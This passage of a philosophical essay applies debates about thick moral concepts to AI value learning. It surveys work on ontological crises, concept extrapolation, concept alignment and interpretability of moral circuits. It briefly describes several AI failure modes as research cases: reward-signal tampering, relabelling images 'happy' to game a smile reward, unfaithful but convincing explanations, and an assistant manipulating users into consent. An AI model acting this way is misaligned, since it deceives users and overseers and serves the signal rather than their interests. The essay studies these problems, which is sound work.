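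For the same reason, these records can't settle the dispute about Separability. If a word still expresses blame but now applies to new cases, a separationist can say that its descriptive content changed and its evaluative content didn't, while a defender of Inseparability can say that people replaced one concept with another under the same name. The records are more useful for studying how people extend blame to new cases, provided that somebody recorded what people thought of the conduct before they changed how they used the word.

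The history behind *Atkins* comes close to this. In 1986 Georgia prepared to execute Jerome Bowden, a man with an intellectual disability, and the public protested. The state had a psychologist test him, learned that his IQ was 65 and executed him the next day. The reaction apparently led Georgia to pass the first state law against such executions. Over the next fifteen years legislators in other states also voted against the practice, without waiting for the courts to call it cruel. When the Supreme Court called it cruel in 2002, it gave their votes as part of its reason.

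## Whether an AI system can keep a value when its concepts change

Legislators in Georgia could decide that executing Jerome Bowden was wrong before any court called it cruel, because they could consider the case itself. An AI system may have no such independent judgment. If engineers define its goal using concepts that the system later replaces with better ones, the goal may no longer refer to anything in its model of the world.

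*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for the problem that arises when an agent's goal is defined in terms of one ontology and the agent adopts another. An agent's ontology is its model of the world, including the states and objects it distinguishes. In De Blanc's example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its makers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and it then cannot tell which states meet its goal.

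Engineers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory. Designers care about what happens in the world, and an agent that pursues only a signal may tamper with it.

### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc's alternative was to translate the goal. He assumed that it takes the form of a utility function, which gives each state a number for how desirable it is. His procedure has four steps:

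1. Write the old and new models as finite sets of states. Each model gives the probability that an action will lead from one state to another, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state.
2. Construct a map, φ, that matches each new state with one or more old states and gives each match a probability. Construct a second map in the opposite direction.
3. Choose the two maps that let each model predict the other's state changes and sensor readings as accurately as possible. De Blanc measured the errors by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is larger the worse one probability distribution approximates another.
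4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it matches, weighted by the probabilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o), summing over the old states o.

De Blanc tested a way of carrying utilities over to a new model of the world, using an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. A simple search program matched the two ends of the new corridor with the two ends of the old one, and matched the new middle square with the two old middle squares, with a probability of about one half each. The right-hand end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other square had 0, as most people would expect. If the two old middle squares had been worth 0.2 and 0.6, the new one would have been worth about 0.4.

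He called the method ad hoc and admitted that it covers only one class of models and takes too much computation for large ones.

### When one category becomes two

Suppose the man who goes on holiday leaves his dog with a device that has a microphone and can either wait or give the dog water. The device's model has two states, "quiet" with a utility of 1 and "crying" with a utility of 0. Waiting changes nothing, and water makes a crying dog quiet. Then a vet corrects the model by pointing out that a quiet dog may be either resting or too weak to cry, and that water would revive a weak dog and leave it resting.

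For these two small models, de Blanc's criterion has a definite solution:

| New state | Match in the old model | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| Resting | Quiet, with probability 1 | 1 |
| Too weak to cry | Quiet, with probability 1 | 1 |
| Crying | Crying, with probability 1 | 0 |

The weak dog's state matches "quiet" because the microphone picks up no sound in either. Nothing in the device's goal therefore makes it give water to a silent dog that is dying of thirst. The translation has perfectly preserved the old goal of silence, which was never what the owner wanted.

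Better sensors might produce a partial match. If the weak dog's state matched "quiet" with probability 0.7 and "crying" with probability 0.3, its utility would be 0.7. But because this utility is an average of the old states' utilities, the procedure can never rate a newly discovered state as worse than the worst state in the old model, even though people sometimes discover that something is worse than anything they had thought of.

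De Blanc doesn't discuss thick concepts, but his procedure seems to assume something like Descriptive Equivalence, the thesis that each thick concept has the same extension as some neutral description. The old utilities belong to states described in neutral terms. A table of utilities can record any list of cruel acts, even one with no pattern. But the procedure can extend the list correctly to new states only if cruel acts resemble each other in what leads to them, what they lead to, and how they appear to the sensors. McDowell's outsider fails to learn "cruel" because he can't tell from neutral resemblances of this kind which new acts are cruel.

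### What the old concept was for

Kaj Sotala suggested that an agent could decide how to draw a new distinction by asking what its old concept had been useful for. Before aeroplanes, landowners had little need to say how far up their property extended. When pilots began to fly over it, people could ask what they wanted from owning land and from flying. A plane high overhead did the owner no harm, so people could let it pass without giving up what they valued in ownership.

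In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala describes values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which is roughly its estimate of how much reward to expect from a situation. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), presents this definition as an alternative to the usual one based on preferences, which Sotala considered inadequate.

The proposal helps the device only if its reward depended on more than silence. If the device had earned its reward when the owner came home to a healthy dog, it could learn that a resting dog leads to this reward and a dog too weak to cry doesn't. If the reward came from the microphone, the device would still value both states equally. Sotala wanted the reward to remain defined in terms of the old model, so that an AI told to stay in a box couldn't decide that quantum physics had made "in the box" meaningless. This prevents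 convenient redefinitions, but it also preserves the old model's omissions.

Sotala also noticed that values can outlast the rewards that produced them. A child whose parents praise her for sharing her toys will eventually share them without praise. Stevenson made a similar point about "culture", which people went on admiring after the word's descriptive meaning had changed. If values can become independent of the rewards that produced them, knowing which rewards a concept once served may not reveal what somebody values now.

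### One successor or several

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, uses "model splintering" for the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal and "concept extrapolation" for extending the goal to the concepts that replace them. In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he pointed out that an old concept may have one clear successor or several. Energy survived the change from Newton's physics to Einstein's in a recognisable form. "Temperature" has at least two successors, a physical quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold, and anyone who valued a comfortable temperature would have to choose between them.

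Armstrong's example of the danger is an AI that earns rewards for pictures of smiling people. In its training data, every smiling picture has the word "happy" written on it and every other picture has the word "sad", so the smile and the word predict the reward equally well. If the system becomes able to edit the words, it can write "happy" on a picture of a miserable face. Armstrong wanted it to notice that the word and the smile no longer matched and to generate several candidates for what the reward had been about, rather than guess which feature mattered.

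*CoinRun* (2023) tested concept extrapolation in a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training, so getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end described the goal equally well. An agent using the method then explored new levels without any reward. It learned to go back for the coin in situations where an ordinary agent got stuck, but it had received one bit of extra information to choose between the two goals. A more cautious version without that bit pursued the average of the two. The method could therefore identify the possible goals, but the training didn't show which one was intended.

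*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) had argued earlier that year that AI alignment requires this ability. Armstrong now calls his project value generalisation, and his *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) sets out a plan for a small research team to pursue it. According to *Value generalisation 2*, another of his recent essays, a system can drop a concept such as "human" from its model of the world if it predicts just as well without it, because it can test its predictions. It has no such test for its values, so some concept, or a mixture of several, must fill the role that "human" plays in those values even when "human" is no longer useful for prediction.

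This is close to the question of what persists when people revise a thick concept, and Armstrong doesn't claim to have answered it. In 2022 he thought no theory showed that concept extrapolation must work or that it must fail. His favourite example of success was the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the people who wrote that phrase didn't intend. Dworkin would say that the later reformers understood equality better. Armstrong didn't rely on that claim, because he doubts that human values have a true essence to discover.

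Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, thinks that AI systems will themselves cause concepts to split. Suppose developers train a system to value transparency, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly, and it later becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. On Spizzirri's account, "transparency" has then split into clear explanation and faithful explanation, and the original training can't favour either because the distinction didn't exist at the time.

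That last point is doubtful. People have always known that a clear explanation can be a lie, and those who asked for transparency presumably wanted the truth. The developers seem to have written down a poor criterion for a concept they already had, much as the town may have done when it left neglect out of "cruel". Spizzirri's example of consent is harder to dismiss. An assistant might win somebody's trust because trusting users are easier to help, and then get their explicit approval for things they would once have refused. People already had words for seduction and manipulation, but they might honestly disagree about whether either word applies here.

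### Misreading someone who has different concepts

An AI system has to know how people see their situation to learn what they value from what they do. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can be reached only through buildings, and Alice doesn't know the buildings are unlocked. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude from her visits to the restaurant that she likes it better.

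The researchers simulated such choices in small mazes and compared two programs. One inferred only what the walker wanted, while the other also inferred whether the walker had noticed that certain squares were passable. When the walker hadn't noticed them and preferred the goal behind them, the first program confidently inferred the wrong preference and the second inferred the right one. In that scenario, 70% of 100 human participants judged correctly, compared with at least 98% in each of the other three. The second program's inferences correlated with people's at 0.970 and the first program's at 0.757. The correlations cover only four scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than the first program's failure in the difficult one.

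An observer could misread the children on the town's beach in the same way. An observer who knew that crabs feel pain, and assumed the children knew it too, would conclude that they enjoyed hurting animals, when they may only have enjoyed the game. A prediction that they would carry on after learning that crabs feel pain might then be wrong about every one of them. To predict how people will respond to a correction, a system has to separate what they believe from what they care about.

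The experiment doesn't test such a prediction, because nobody's concepts change during it. Rane and colleagues also told their program in advance which features a walker might miss, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless more. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues later extended the argument from mazes to AI in general in *Concept Alignment* (2024), and looked to cognitive science for methods. *Alignment Games* (2026) argues that designers can't fully specify in advance what "clear" or "appropriate" will mean in every task, so a person and a system should diagnose and repair their disagreements as they go. That would help them agree about a word today, but their shared meaning could also drift as they keep adjusting to each other.

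### Another meaning of "thick"

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems and institutions use "thick models of value". The term "thick" comes from the philosophical distinction between thick and thin concepts and from thick description in anthropology, but the paper applies it to ways of *representing* values. A ranking of preferences is thin in this sense because it doesn't record why anybody prefers one thing to another. A written principle is also thin, because plain text doesn't commit the system to any view of what values are or how they fit together.

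A concept or model can be thick in the philosophers' sense without being thick in Edelman and colleagues' sense, and vice versa. "Don't be cruel" contains a thick concept in the first sense, but as a line in a list of instructions it isn't a thick model of value. A model that linked "good" to structured reasons could be thick in the second sense, although *good* is the standard example of a thin concept.

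Their proposal is relevant to revision because they want systems to distinguish changes of values that people would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. One suggested test is whether the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. A town that widened its concept of cruelty to include neglect, which it had overlooked, could count the change as an improvement by this test. Another test is whether the new value is more comprehensive than two values that conflict. For example, respect for the person one is talking to might explain when honesty should come before tact.

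But somebody has to judge what counts as an omission, and Edelman and colleagues leave this to the person or community whose values are changing, because they don't want to impose values from outside. A town whose outlook had slowly deteriorated could also sincerely believe its old views had omitted something. Recording the reasons for each change, rather than only a list of preferences, would at least let later critics examine those reasons.

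In one method, a language model interviews people about how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It goes beyond slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice" by asking what people would pay attention to in choosing their words. They might attend to whether the words are kind or compassionate. Kindness and compassion are thick concepts, so a system that stores these answers still has to work out what counts as kind in cases nobody discussed. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical.

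### What researchers find inside language models

Language models learn to use words like "wrong" and "rude" from text, and researchers can examine the internal components that produce a model's verdicts. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked what these components respond to. When a model completes "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", a component that affects the answer might respond to moral content, to judgments based on any kind of norm, or only to the word "morally".

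To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in only a few words, such as "comforting" and "mocking" a crying child. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing what each was for. Of the 227 pairs that passed, 80 concerned morality, 107 concerned prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence, and 40 described better and worse things without judging anyone's conduct. The researchers showed each pair to 14 models with and without the word "morally".

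The researchers focused on attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another. They copied a head's output from the better version of a phrase into the model's processing of the worse one, and measured how far the answer moved towards words like "right" and away from words like "wrong". They had already used other phrases to pick out ten heads in each model that seemed to carry moral information.

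These heads also contribute to normative judgments that aren't moral. With the word "morally" present, their share of the total effect was the same on moral pairs as on the other normative pairs (ratio 1.00, 97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (interval 0.84 to 0.96). So the models use largely the same heads to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut. When something good or bad happened to a person but nobody's conduct was in question, the heads' share without "morally" was as large as for the normative pairs.

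Another kind of component did respond to the word "morally". The researchers broke down the models' internal activity into simpler patterns, called features, and looked for those that separated moral from neutral prompts. In one model, a group of 91 features averaged an activation of 0.150 on moral prompts, which fell to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally" at the end. On neutral prompts, the average rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when "morally" was added. Anyone who used these features to track the model's concept of morality would mostly have been detecting the word "morally".

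The models still had information about which standard applied. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, they gave the annotators' answer the highest probability for 81 to 92% of prompts. In seven of eight models, removing the internal direction associated with moral words weakened the moral verdict by 2 to 11%.

A general mechanism for evaluating, with separate information about the kind of case, isn't clear support for Separability, because the models were answering with thin words, such as "good" and "wrong". The study doesn't show whether a model that calls something cruel represents the description and the blame separately, and Liga and colleagues don't claim that it does. They also take no side in the dispute about whether human moral judgment is a separate ability.

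The study is even less informative about persistence. It makes only one comparison over time, between models before and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. The effect was divided among the heads in nearly the same way before and after, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. But instruction tuning isn't meant to change what a model classifies as wrong. If further training taught a model that mocking children was harmless, the same heads might produce the new verdict. A model could also still assign blame after further training but use different heads to do so.

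Other internal measurements have the same limitation. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) intervened on models' representations of moral concepts to see how their judgments changed, which can show what those representations do in the model as it stands. A series that includes *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also followed one model during its initial training. A simple classifier could soon read moral content from the model's internal activity, and its accuracy then levelled off. Adding noise to the activity revealed that the encoding was still developing, so steady accuracy doesn't show that the encoding has stopped changing.

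### Changing the concept and checking the verdict

The most direct test would change how a model applies a concept and then check whether its approval or blame changes too. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) took the first step by altering models so that, for instance, cheating on an exam illustrated "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". Most methods made the new word the model's top choice almost every time. When the researchers reworded the action, a method that trains a small add-on to the model scored 0.86 out of 1, while one that rewrites a few of the model's weights scored 0.27.

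Ripa and Davies didn't test whether the altered model rated cheating more favorably. It might call cheating creative and still advise against it, or it might also treat cheating as good, since "creative" is usually praise. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to change a model's values by changing its words. The main experiments also used GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

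Two studies from October 2026 supply other parts of such a test. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* told a model that "letter" means "mouse". The probability that it would complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" in line with the new meaning rose from 0% to 59%. This shows that the model could adopt a new description, but "letter" carries no praise or blame that could be lost. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* trained models on the reactions of somebody with a particular belief, then tested whether the models had acquired the belief. It separated this effect from a general shift towards positive or negative answers and found the effect about twice as strong as the shift (coefficients of 0.36 and 0.18). The same kind of analysis could show whether blame had transferred to a particular new case or the model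 had just become more negative.

Researchers could combine these methods to run the "drelling" experiment on a language model. They could train it on thousands of passages of the islanders' contemptuous talk, which would give it far more practice with the word than volunteers get in an hour. They could then train it on passages that extend the word to unlicensed dogs without criticising the owners. Comparing the model's attention heads before and after would be more useful here, because the researchers would know which verdicts had changed and which had stayed the same.
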